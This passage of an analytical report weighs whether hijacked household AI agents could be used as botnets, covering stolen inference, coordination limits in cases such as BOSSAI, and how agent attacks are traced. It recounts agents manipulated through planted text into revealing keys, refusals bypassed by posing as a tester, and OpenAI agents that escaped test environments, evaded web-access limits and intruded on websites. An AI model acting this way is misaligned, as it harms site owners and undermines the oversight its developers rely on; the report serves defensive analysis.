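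The thieves usually got in with stolen credentials for a company's cloud account. In several cases, they switched on AI services that the company had never used, and the charges appeared on its bill (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*).

Some thieves use the access themselves and others sell it. Middlemen, whom Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool stolen access and resell it through online shops, often leaving the break-ins to other criminals. One shop offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a single victim company was charged nearly $1 million. Muncaster reported that Google expects criminals to put this business ahead of cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

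Stolen access lasts until somebody notices, which can take weeks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that an intruder used about $600,000 worth of its inference over three weeks. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a rented server when a flaw in the software for managing them turned off the login check. The intruder then got one of the agents to reveal the key to its model account. METR's experiments normally use so much inference that the increase did not stand out. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free and offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

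This intruder had someone else's agent following instructions and had arranged lasting access to the server, but used the stolen key for the work METR described. Although this is only one case, the choice makes sense. A key works from anywhere and with any program, while an agent has other tasks and an owner who may check on it. For someone who wants computing power, a personal agent may be useful mainly as a source of keys.

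Thieves can also use a stolen key to attack other people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) mentions a cruder practice, in which people get a company's customer-service chatbot to do unrelated work such as writing code. This also gives them free use of someone else's assistant, but the article ranks it as low-level theft compared with accessing the model account directly.

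### Paid and resold accounts

Attackers can also pay for ordinary commercial services. Several in the documented intrusions did, so the price evidently did not stop them. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, others avoid paying because providers close accounts that they link to malicious activity and because a payment method leaves a trail for investigators.

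Resellers offer lower prices and more anonymity. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reported discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscriptions, and Techzine reported 40% to 60% for an earlier campaign. Some of this access comes from free credits instead of stolen keys. Kirk, who works for the identity company Okta, described sellers who open fake accounts in bulk to collect providers' trial and start-up credits. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up with an AI video company from 251 internet addresses. When a fake account succeeds, the company that gave away the credit bears the cost.

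The resale market is a poor measure of how much computing attackers use. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that many buyers in this market are developers who only want inexpensive access. Kirk thought it highly probable that people in China also use resellers to get around regional restrictions.

Unit 42 warned that a reseller may send buyers' requests to an inferior model or search their sessions for valuable data. A criminal who plans an attack through a reseller also reveals the plan to another criminal. The supply may not last either. The blogger gogoduck912, who spent six weeks tracing the market, described it as slowly collapsing under pressure from Anthropic's lawyers, academics with statistical tools and its own shaky economics.

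### Open-weight models on other people's hardware

An attacker can avoid paying to run an open-weight model by putting it on hacked machines. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google suspected a China-linked espionage group of installing such a model in cloud systems it had already broken into. SiliconANGLE reported a separate case in April, in which an attacker used an exposed access token to start high-performance graphics processors at a victim's expense.

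This kind of access could last longer than a stolen key, because no AI company sees the requests. In earlier intrusions, the espionage group had kept access to some research networks for more than a year, though Ticong did not say how long the model ran. The victim can still notice the extra computing, but Ticong pointed out that research institutions already use a lot of computing power and may overlook the increase. The attacker also has to set up the model and keep it running.

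| Source | Who pays for inference | What else the attacker gains | How long access lasts | What makes it unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked personal agents | The owner, up to the limit of the plan | The owner's accounts, files and contacts | Unknown | Refusals, interruptions and small allowances |
| Stolen model access | The account holder | Some anonymity, and sometimes a way into the victim's cloud systems | About three weeks in two reported cases | A sudden large bill can give the theft away |
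| Paid or resold accounts | The attacker, though theft or free credits often subsidise resold access | Anonymity, if bought from a reseller | Until the provider closes the account | Bans, substituted models and prying resellers |
| Open-weight model on rented or stolen hardware | The attacker or the hardware's owner | Freedom from a model provider's monitoring | While the attacker pays the rent, or until the victim notices | The attacker has to maintain it, and the choice of models is limited |

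### What comes with a personal agent

A criminal could also use a model running on a stolen key to email Ines's friend who is expecting a payment, but the email would come from an address the friend has never seen. Writing the email takes very little inference, so Ines's agent is valuable to a criminal almost entirely because it has access to her account and her friend trusts her.

Attackers already use one victim's relationships to reach the next. Anthropic found that data thieves who break into an online software supplier often use what they steal to get into its customers' systems. Its report also lists OpenClaw installations among the targets that opportunistic criminals attack with prompt injection, but does not describe what the criminals did with the installations.

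But an attacker can get into someone's accounts without an agent. Kirk's team examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of session tokens that still worked. A session token keeps a person signed in to a website, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. Anthropic also described a Russian espionage operation that took over people's WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations while hiding signs that anyone was reading them.

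The agent's advantage over these methods is therefore smaller than it first appears. A hijacked agent works from the owner's computer, where its activity looks normal, and it may remember months of the owner's affairs. This could help a lot with a fraud that depends on timing and personal detail, but it matters much less to a thief who only wants to copy a mailbox.

### One household's subscription

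Ines and Paul's subscription shows how little computing a thief could take from a household. According to Duggan, a legitimate plan comparable to the one the reseller offered for $60 typically costs $100 to $250 a month. The table shows how long the charges in Google's report would have paid for such a plan.

| Fraudulent charges | Equivalent at $100 a month | Equivalent at $250 a month |
|---|---|---|
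| $100,000, run up in a day | 1,000 months, or 83 years | 400 months, or 33 years |
| $1 million, before access was revoked | 10,000 months, or 833 years | 4,000 months, or 333 years |

A flat subscription also has a usage limit. Once the couple's allowance runs out, the agent has to wait for it to renew, unless they have agreed to pay for more. If they are on the $100 plan, a thief can therefore take at most the inference that $100 buys them each month, and normally less on a cheaper plan.

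Hijacking agents in more households closes the gap only slowly. If an operator controlled 3,000 agents, each on a $100-a-month plan, the plans would cost their owners $300,000 a month in total, or about $10,000 a day. Using every allowance in full would give the operator a tenth of what Google saw thieves take from one organisation in a day, and all 3,000 owners would find that their assistants had stopped working. Using a tenth of each allowance would be less noticeable but would yield only about $1,000 of usage a day.

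This calculation values the inference at what the owners pay for it. A flat plan may include more inference than the same money would buy at pay-per-use prices. If it included ten times as much, the cautious operator would get $10,000 worth a day, still far less than the single theft in Google's report.

The gap suggests that people who steal computing will be drawn to accounts with no spending limit, especially where a large bill may go unnoticed for a while. Small companies can have such accounts too. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a three-person software team in Mexico whose AI bill rose from about $180 a month to $82,000 over two days. The team said Google had not offered to reduce the charge. Kirk mentions a software architect who received an unexpected bill of $25,000.

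Ines and Paul could face a similar bill if their agent ran on a metered key without a spending cap. Unit 42 found that many providers don't limit how much an account can use, and that victims have little chance of getting their money back. A cap would protect the couple from most of this loss, and Google recommends one for businesses.

This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to data theft. The couple's email contains the same bank statements and private letters whether they pay $20 a month for their agent or $250. A thief could search it for a few useful messages without using much of their allowance, and a spending cap wouldn't prevent this. People with small subscriptions may still have savings, employers and trusting relatives for a thief to target, even though their agents are poor sources of computing power.

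### Whether victims' payments remove the cost barrier

Lee's point about the cost of running an AI botnet is weaker if the victims pay, which is what the operators of the agent caught by Symantec's decoy intended. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned in Sugue's article of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if organisations don't secure their AI access.

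The reply is partly right. The criminals who attacked a French retailer with a stolen key had about three weeks of inference at someone else's expense. But somebody had to steal the key, and will have to steal another when it stops working. Buyers of stolen access pay other criminals to do this, and Google found that average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to IT Brief.

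Attackers also can't spend a victim's money indefinitely. A flat plan limits them to its allowance. On a metered account they can keep spending for weeks, but the more they spend, the more likely someone is to check the bill. Victims' payments therefore make a short, intense attack much easier, but they help much less with the persistent botnet that Amodei described, because its operator would have to keep finding new accounts.

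### Whether stolen access makes hijacking pointless

The opposite claim is that stolen model access is so easy to get that hijacking personal agents isn't worth the trouble. There is certainly a large trade in stolen access. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI systems, an average of 972 a day, and described a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers. Unit 42 investigated cases in which thieves used stolen credentials in a resale service within minutes of getting them.

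Rising prices make a glut less plausible. Google found that demand had grown sharply, and that some password-stealing programs now also look for coding assistants' configuration files, which may contain keys. Thieves would have less reason to widen their search if good keys were plentiful. The data Kirk's team examined contained thousands of working session tokens but only dozens of working model keys.

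Even so, access can become more expensive and still cost less than hijacking agents. Resellers still undercut the providers by a wide margin, and an attacker who buys from them doesn't have to hijack agents in thousands of households or keep control of them. For someone who only wants computing, the claim that buying is cheaper seems largely correct. It fails for someone who wants to write to Ines's friends as Ines, because stolen inference doesn't include access to her email account.

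If providers capped spending by default and shut down more of the resellers, stolen access would be scarcer, and some thieves might hijack household agents instead. But they would still get only small allowances from these agents, so more attackers would probably turn to open-weight models than to agents like Ines and Paul's.

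## Whether many agents can be made to work together

Attackers can already run about ten agents of their own at once, and a hijacker could probably get thousands of strangers' agents to do the same simple job separately. Nobody has shown that agents belonging to many different owners can carry out a long intrusion together. This limits some crimes much more than others, because many profitable ones need hardly any cooperation between agents.

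### What coordination has to achieve

The operator of a botnet has to give its members orders, keep them from repeating one another's work and find out what they achieved. Some attacks, such as flooding a website, need almost none of this, because the machines only need the same target and starting time and have nothing to report.

Guessing passwords for a large number of accounts takes more organisation, because the operator has to divide the list of accounts among the machines and collect the passwords that work. But the machines still don't depend on one another, so if one fails, the operator loses only that machine's share of the list.

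A long intrusion needs far more coordination, because each step depends on earlier ones. Someone who wants a hospital's records may have to get into the network, learn its layout, gain access to more accounts and copy the data without setting off an alarm. A false report from one agent early on can waste all the work that follows, and one clumsy agent can alert the defenders to the rest.

Suppose an agent gets any one step right 90% of the time. If 10,000 agents each attempt one independent step, about 9,000 succeed. If ten steps have to succeed in a row and nobody corrects failures, the sequence works about 35% of the time, and a sequence of twenty steps works about 12% of the time. An attacker would do better by noticing failures and trying again, but an operator with thousands of agents can't watch each one closely.

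### Directing agents instead of machines

An operator can give agents a general aim instead of exact orders, and so doesn't need to know who each owner's friends are or which language they speak.

This freedom also makes the results harder to trust. An agent's written report of what it did may be wrong, so the time the operator saves on giving orders may go to checking reports. If 1,000 agents each sent one report a day and a person needed five minutes to check each, the checking would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for ten people.

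Hijacked agents would also differ in what they are able and willing to do. Ines and Paul's agent can pay bills and send email, while a neighbour's might only read a calendar. Anyone coordinating them would have to find out what each agent can do, and that would change whenever an owner interrupted an agent or turned off its computer.

Braincap's *The synthetic employee on your network* argues that "ten thousand unstable agents produce, mostly, garbage." This seems right when someone has to combine the agents' findings, but it underestimates how useful such agents are for fraud, where the operator can ignore their reports and wait to see which victims send money.

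### BOSSAI: twelve agents with a person in the middle

Some of the best evidence on coordination comes from an attacker's server. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a system of 12 AI agents aimed at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the attacker's command history, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). From these files, Acronis' researchers could see what the agents did and what they left to a human.

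Nine of the agents were active during the period that Acronis examined. Some built and maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses, attacked targets or wrote reports. Acronis described them as working together, but they did not communicate directly, and a person did most of the coordinating. The operator moved results between them by hand, often pasting one agent's report into another to continue an attack (Lagonsin, 2026, *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*).

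The agents collected data or got into systems at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, a success rate of 5% at most. In Taiwan they took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, and found heart readings and ambulance video on a platform that required no login. In Thailand the attacker identified 489 possible targets at 45 institutions, and the agents took data from three universities. In Mexico they compiled about 206,800 phone records with names and addresses. Much of this work is easy to divide among agents because a failure at one university doesn't affect the attempt at the next.

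Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or break in, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator had to carry out the attacks with locally run models whose safety training had been removed. These were less capable and gave him false results. More than half of the serious findings from one of his tools were false, and some agents counted failed tests as successes. A scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre.

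The operator had also told the agents not to bother him. One of them came across a Honduran military system and dropped it because it seemed to fall outside the task. Acronis found that the agents sometimes produced more data than one person could handle. It concluded that AI had given the operator greater reach without necessarily making him more sophisticated.

There may have been more than one attacker, though. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says three hackers set up BOSSAI and sold news of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which could approach the families before their competitors did. Investigators searched eight places on 12 and 13 November, according to 張 (2026), *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*. Two of the alleged hackers and a funeral operator are in custody, and the third alleged hacker is on bail, according to 詹 (2026), *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*. The funeral operator is also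 accused of buying radios to get the same information by listening in on ambulance crews.

Acronis was highly confident that one person ran the system, which could be true even with three suspects if the other two did different work. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) also cautions that nobody has shown that the three suspects were responsible for every attack Acronis described. But if three people shared the supervision, each looked after only three active agents, which makes BOSSAI a weaker example of how many agents one person can supervise.

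### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

An attack that Google reported in September 2026 needed much less human work once it had started. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, Mandiant investigators traced it to someone who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, probably for money. The attacker built a multi-agent system from an AI coding chatbot and instructions prepared in advance. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) noted that the system stole thousands of outside parties' credentials in that time.

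The system needed no operator to solve technical problems or change the internet addresses it used. It is less clear whether a person or an agent made the original break-in. SiliconANGLE attributed that step to the attacker, while ITPro's *Google cyber researchers warn hackers are ramping up automated attacks* reported that the attackers used agents for it too. In either case, people mainly chose the aim and prepared the instructions, whereas BOSSAI's operator had to keep stepping in.

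Stealing credentials in bulk suits this approach because each stolen password is useful whether or not the next attempt works, so the agents need little coordination. The total also doesn't show how many of the passwords led to anything valuable. The case is strong evidence that agents can repeat a well-prepared job very quickly, but weaker evidence that they can manage a long intrusion by themselves.

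Speed matters for hijacking because an operator might lose many agents within days. A six-hour job can finish before most owners notice. Hultquist, the Google analyst, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". They already seem to be moving that way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in mid-November, describes attackers increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems.

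### Agents that build on earlier results

An attack on Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026 came closer to a connected intrusion. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers abroad had used AI agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The AI company Dream found that one Chinese-speaking operator had run up to eight agents at once. OODA Loop's *China-linked hacker shows AI capabilities in APAC attack* reported that the agents searched for weaknesses, attacked, and evaluated the results to improve their next attempts.

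Codekeeper reported at least 85 compromised government accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records. The attackers then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. They built their system from two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. A program that many households use can therefore take part in a serious intrusion, at least when an attacker sets it up for that purpose.

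People still did some of the work. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep pointed out that somebody had picked the target and set the objective, and the ministry said the attackers had combined agents with manual work. Braincap noted that even these eight agents had to check findings repeatedly because their output was unreliable.

Far larger groups can cooperate under some conditions. About 700 of OpenAI's test agents organised among themselves and then joined the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Those agents shared a developer and a task, whereas hijacked agents would not.

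### What carries over to strangers' agents

BOSSAI's operator could replace a model that refused to help. Someone who hijacks Ines and Paul's agent through planted text normally has to use the model the couple chose. That is probably a commercial model, and commercial models would not attack for BOSSAI. Refusals don't always stop an attacker, though. The operator of the dental clinic botnet got help from Google's agent by posing as an authorised tester. Models are also less likely to refuse a task that looks ordinary, such as writing to a friend about a payment.

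A botnet operator would also have less control over the agents' permissions, and less ability to supervise them, than the attackers in Taiwan had. Those attackers had set up their own agents and could give them whatever tools the work required. They could also read the agents' output and step in at any time. An operator with thousands of household agents would have to leave most decisions to the agents, and BOSSAI's agents made poor decisions when their operator did that.

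The hijacker does have one advantage in the agents' similarity, which could make them easier to recruit and also lets the hijacker reuse the same orders in many households. This helps agents do the same thing in parallel, but it doesn't help one agent judge whether another's report is true. Agents running the same model may even make the same mistake.

The last column of the table is a judgement based on these differences, since nobody has published a test of such a botnet.

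| Job | What the members need from one another | What attackers' own agents have done | Outlook for hijacked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a website | The same target and starting time | Little reason to use agents, since ordinary botnets do this well | Possible, but refusals would weaken the flood |
| Sending fraudulent messages to owners' contacts | Almost nothing | The cases above offer little evidence | Good, since each agent can work alone |
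| Collecting passwords or records | A divided list of targets | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Plausible in short bursts |
| Carrying out a long intrusion | Accurate findings at the right time | Several breaches, with people choosing targets and helping along the way | Poor with the agents that are easiest to hijack |

Better models could help long intrusions succeed by making fewer false reports. But an attacker who can use a better model directly has little reason to give the hardest part of the work to hijacked assistants.

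### What would show that someone had done it

Zenity Labs' experiment on Moltbook did not test whether the agents that responded could work together. Even simultaneous attacks from many households would not show that agents can do so, because they could all be following the same order without communicating with each other.

Convincing evidence that hijacked agents can work together would come from agents with different owners, none of whom had agreed to the work. Investigators would have to show that one agent's discovery changed what another owner's agent did next against the same target, and that no person had passed the information between them. They would probably need records as complete as those on BOSSAI's server, because internet traffic alone rarely shows why an agent took a particular step.

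A weaker sign of coordination, which may appear sooner, would be hijacked agents in different homes each working through a separate part of the same list, with little overlap. This would show that their operator had learned to divide the work, which would be enough for large-scale theft even if the agents never learned from one another.

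## Whether attacks through other people's agents can be traced

Investigators could probably trace an attack by hijacked agents to the households where the agents run, and often show that the owners had not ordered it. Finding whoever hijacked the agents would be much harder. Agents leave written records that ordinary malware does not, but the most informative records published so far came from attackers' own machines, where the attackers themselves were typing.

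### Machine, account and operator

Suppose Ines's friend loses money after an email from Ines's address asks for payment into a new bank account. An investigator would have three separate questions to answer:

- which machine sent the email
- which agent or account acted
- who directed it

Investigators might use the email company's records to trace the message to the couple's internet connection within days, and the records would identify Ines's account. It would be harder to tell whether Ines typed the message, her agent wrote it or a thief signed in as her, because all three can leave similar entries. Proving that the agent wrote it would still not show whose instructions it was following.

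Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) argues that attribution is a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts establish how the attackers got in. Operational analysts work out the overall design of the attack and profile the attacker. Political leaders and their advisers judge who was responsible, why, and how to respond. Confidence tends to fall as the questions get broader, because the code used in a break-in rarely reveals a motive.

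Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the computers. When spies broke into the US Defense Department and NASA in the late 1990s, American investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings. They could not attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty until they had done this. In a 2014 case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's nickname to a real person through registration data, then used that person's online photographs to identify a Chinese military building in Shanghai.

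Investigators might not put much effort into tracing fraud by hijacked agents. Rid and Buchanan observed that the damage an attack causes often determines how much anyone spends investigating it. If 10,000 victims in different countries each lost $200, the operator would have taken $2 million, but most police forces would see only a few small complaints.

### Why the evidence points to the owner

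Rid and Buchanan explained that what investigators can learn from a machine used in an attack depends on whether the attacker hijacked, rented or owned it. Investigators may be able to trace a rented server to the attacker through the hosting company's registration records, and a machine the attacker owns may reveal a location. The records of a hijacked machine mostly describe its innocent owner.

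The records of a hijacked television box point only to the couple's internet connection, while a hijacked agent's records also point to Ines's email account, where another message in her usual style would not stand out.

Some of the usual clues about an attacker would instead reflect the household whose agent was hijacked. American prosecutors supported a 2014 case against five Chinese officers partly with evidence of their working hours, since their control system went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. A hijacked agent's activity would depend partly on when the couple's computer was on and when their mail arrived, and its emails would be in the language Ines uses with her friends.

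Agents have already left records that could point to the wrong person. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that found other people's access keys online and used them to collect public crime statistics from an FBI website. Anyone who checked only which keys the site had accepted would have traced the requests to the keys' owners. But the agents had also written their queries, including one of the keys, into a public log at Vanderbilt University, which helped a researcher work out what had happened.

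### What the logs contain

Ordinary botnet malware usually receives a short command and carries it out. An agent works through text, so its session log may contain the instructions it read, the tools it used and the results. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has collected many such logs from attackers' machines, where programs such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini had saved them. The Gemini logs in the dental clinic case were saved in much the same way.

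Talos could often tell from the logs what an attacker wanted. One person asked for help testing the defences of a home network, but later messages showed that they were building a tool to flood websites and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Talos could also judge attackers' skill from the questions they asked. The operator of the bulk-email system described below understood email delivery well but left almost all the programming to the model.

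The logs were much less useful for identifying people. An attacker mining cryptocurrency wrote almost entirely in colloquial Turkish, which Talos took as strong evidence of a Turkish speaker and weaker evidence of someone living in Turkey. Talos cautioned that language alone cannot establish nationality or location. In another case, the attacker's working notes were in French, and an instruction file recorded that the user spoke French to the program, but Talos had only medium confidence that the attacker was a French speaker.

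Talos came closest to identifying an operator in the bulk-email case, using sources outside the logs. The company listed in the website's registration records also appeared in articles written about the site about fifteen years earlier. The model had accepted the operator's claim that the addresses belonged to former members, but those articles and old complaints contradicted it.

Even a complete log may not show whether a user's work was legitimate. In 64 sessions, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker described their work as security testing. Talos found some evidence of a genuine consultancy job, but also attempts to guess passwords on a server that the user had acknowledged was not part of the target.

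All these people were talking to their own agents. The log on Ines and Paul's computer would contain the planted text and what the agent did next, but not the operator's questions, complaints and working notes. It could be good evidence that somebody had hijacked the agent but contain few clues about who did it. The planted text might be only a few sentences long, and a model might have written it.

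### What a provider can add

Model providers have sometimes identified attackers who used their models, as Anthropic did with the Chinese spying campaign. The ShinyHunters case is closer to hijacking because the attackers used a victim's stolen key. Anthropic still linked the activity to suspected members of the group. But those attackers sent their own requests, whereas most requests from a hijacked agent would come from its owner, with the botnet operator's text mixed in.

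A provider could also compare sessions across accounts. If it found the same planted paragraph in 3,000 customers' sessions, it could reasonably conclude that one operator was behind them, and the sessions might show which web page or skill the paragraph came from. Investigators could then ask the hosting company or marketplace who posted it. This is probably the best way to trace a hijacked agent to its operator, although the operator might have used another stolen account to post the paragraph. For agents that run open-weight models at home, investigators would have to get the logs from each household.

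Providers don't always notice what is in their records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

### How long it took to identify OpenAI's agents

The incidents involving OpenAI's agents were a real test of whether agents' activity can be traced. Outside researchers had to work out whose agents had been active on websites months earlier. No outsider was directing the agents, so the researchers did not have to look for a criminal operator.

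One target was RubyGems, a public library of add-on code for the programming language Ruby. In May 2026 somebody uploaded so many malicious packages that the site stopped accepting new users for four days. In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Edwards (2026) examined the packages that week and could not tell what they were for, since they mainly collected public council documents. Edwards suggested spam, an experimental worm, an automated data collector or a test of the site's defences. Edwards also thought one detail of the code showed "confident, experienced Ruby authorship".

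Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) that a group of OpenAI's agents was responsible. Agents had submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May alone. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool classified the samples it checked as entirely AI-generated. The tasks also closely resembled those of the agents on the German wiki.

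The names and the detection result were weak evidence by themselves. Anyone can put "oai" in a name, and AI-written code could come from any company's model or from a criminal using one. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) found the resemblance to the wiki activity most convincing, because OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

Edwards's misreading of the code matters for future cases. Investigators have long used code quality to estimate an attacker's skill, but when a model writes the code, they may learn little from its quality about the person responsible.

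Kitts and colleagues could not say why the agents had chosen RubyGems, because they had only the public packages to work from. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained the choice to the Wall Street Journal, saying that the agents were not supposed to have web access and had turned RubyGems into a makeshift browser. However, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported four days later that OpenAI was still looking into the researchers' findings.

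The agents on the German wiki should have been easier to trace. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that public server logs also pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), the agents stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The activity began in May and a moderator was deleting pages by June, but researchers did not recognise what it was until late August. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known about it for weeks before the researchers published.

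Hugging Face learned much sooner who was responsible for an intrusion. It reported the intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and OpenAI took responsibility the following week.

The non-profit research lab Transluce found further agent activity in the records of urlquery.net, a service that scans websites for security threats. Cable, Chiu and colleagues' *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026) separated higher-confidence from moderate-confidence evidence and linked "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. A week later, their *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) described failed attacks on American and Canadian government websites. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department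 and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that Transluce did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics were consistent with its agents' earlier behaviour. The school statistics the agents were looking for seemed to match a question in a Google benchmark, which suggests they were trying to answer it but doesn't identify who ran them.

| Target | Activity in 2026 | Public link to OpenAI | Main evidence | OpenAI's response |
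|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 21 July | OpenAI's own admission | Confirmed |
| German wiki | May and June | 4 September | Account names, server logs, visits by employees | Acknowledged within a week |
| RubyGems | Mainly 11 and 12 May | 11 September | Package names and similarity to the wiki tasks | Explained the agents' behaviour, but was still investigating on 15 September |
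| Australian health statistics site | 20 and 21 June | 23 September | Links to activity already attributed to OpenAI | Acknowledged by 24 September |
| University of New Mexico library | 25 and 26 May | Unclear | Similar tactics | None reported |
| US Education Department | 17 June | Not with confidence | Similar tactics | None reported |

Identification took less than two weeks when the developer came forward and three to four months when outsiders had to do it. An operator who kept each hijacked agent for a week would have replaced the whole botnet more than a dozen times in three months.

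The conditions for tracing were also unusually favourable. Many of the agents used names that pointed to their developer, wrote on public pages and worked on similar tasks for months. A single company could check its records and confirm the result. Hijacked agents would appear under their many owners' names, often in private mailboxes, and no operator would come forward to confirm the result.

Still, volunteers have traced some agent activity using public material. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within about a week, his group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. They could read what the agents had posted, but on most of the sites they could not tell who was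 running the agents. Investigators could use the same method to connect fraudulent emails from different households, if enough of the recipients shared them.

### What the owner might have to answer for

An owner who knew nothing about a hijacking would normally have committed no crime. The main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires people to know that their access is unauthorised. But Ines might have to persuade the police of her ignorance after they had seized her computer, because a guilty owner would also blame the agent. The provider's copy of the session could be her best evidence, since she cannot edit it.

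The friend who lost money could try to sue Ines for negligence. The friend would generally have to show that Ines owed a duty of care, that she failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the loss. It would be hard to call her careless for installing a popular program with its default settings. Her defense would be weaker if she had left the agent open to the internet with a one-letter password, or kept using it after a warning that someone had hijacked it. Courts don't yet seem to have settled how much care the owner of a personal agent owes to strangers, and the answer will probably differ between countries.

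The friend might do better to seek compensation from a company with more money, such as the agent's developer or the marketplace that supplied a malicious skill. But most of the companies and projects that Spira and colleagues warned about HalluSquatting did not accept responsibility for the problem, and they would presumably deny it in court too. Even if Ines owed her friend nothing, she might owe her model provider for the stolen inference and could lose her account, because providers' contracts commonly make customers responsible for activity on their accounts.

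It may also be unclear whether the agent did anything illegal. OpenAI accepted that its models had taken unintended actions on the Australian website, and the prime minister called the access unauthorised. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the site's own code had apparently directed visitors to an address that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was unsure whether this counted as hacking in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check what it had done.

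### Giving agents verifiable identities

Some researchers and companies want agents to carry credentials that websites can check. In the simplest version, an issuer such as the agent's developer signs a statement about the agent with a secret cryptographic key. A website can verify the signature without seeing the key, and another program cannot forge it just by using the agent's name. The statement might identify only the developer, or it might identify a particular agent and let the issuer find its owner.

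If the agents on RubyGems had carried such credentials, the site could have contacted their developer in May instead of learning from researchers in September. But the agents were working around limits on their web access, so their requests might never have passed through the system that adds the signature. Credentials are also useful only if many developers issue them and many websites check them, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that documentation across the field was inconsistent.

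Credentials also help less against hijacked agents than against anonymous ones. If Ines and Paul's agent were hijacked, it would still present its genuine credential, which would identify the agent and make the couple look more responsible for the attack. The main benefit would be speed, because a victim could report the agent to the credential's issuer, which could warn the couple the same day.

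A more ambitious version would add a signed record of what the owner has allowed the agent to do. If Paul had authorised his agent only to book trains and pay household bills, a bank could refuse its request to send money to a stranger, and Paul could later show that he had not approved it. But this works only if the permissions are narrow, and people who want a useful assistant tend to give it broad ones. Broad permissions might well cover the email to Ines's friend.

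The main objection to agent identifiers is privacy. If an agent showed every website the same identifier, companies could combine their records and learn what the household reads, buys and worries about. The issuer would have a list connecting agents to real people, which governments would want to search and criminals would want to steal. People with good reasons to browse anonymously, such as someone looking for help with an abusive partner, could lose their anonymity when they use an agent.

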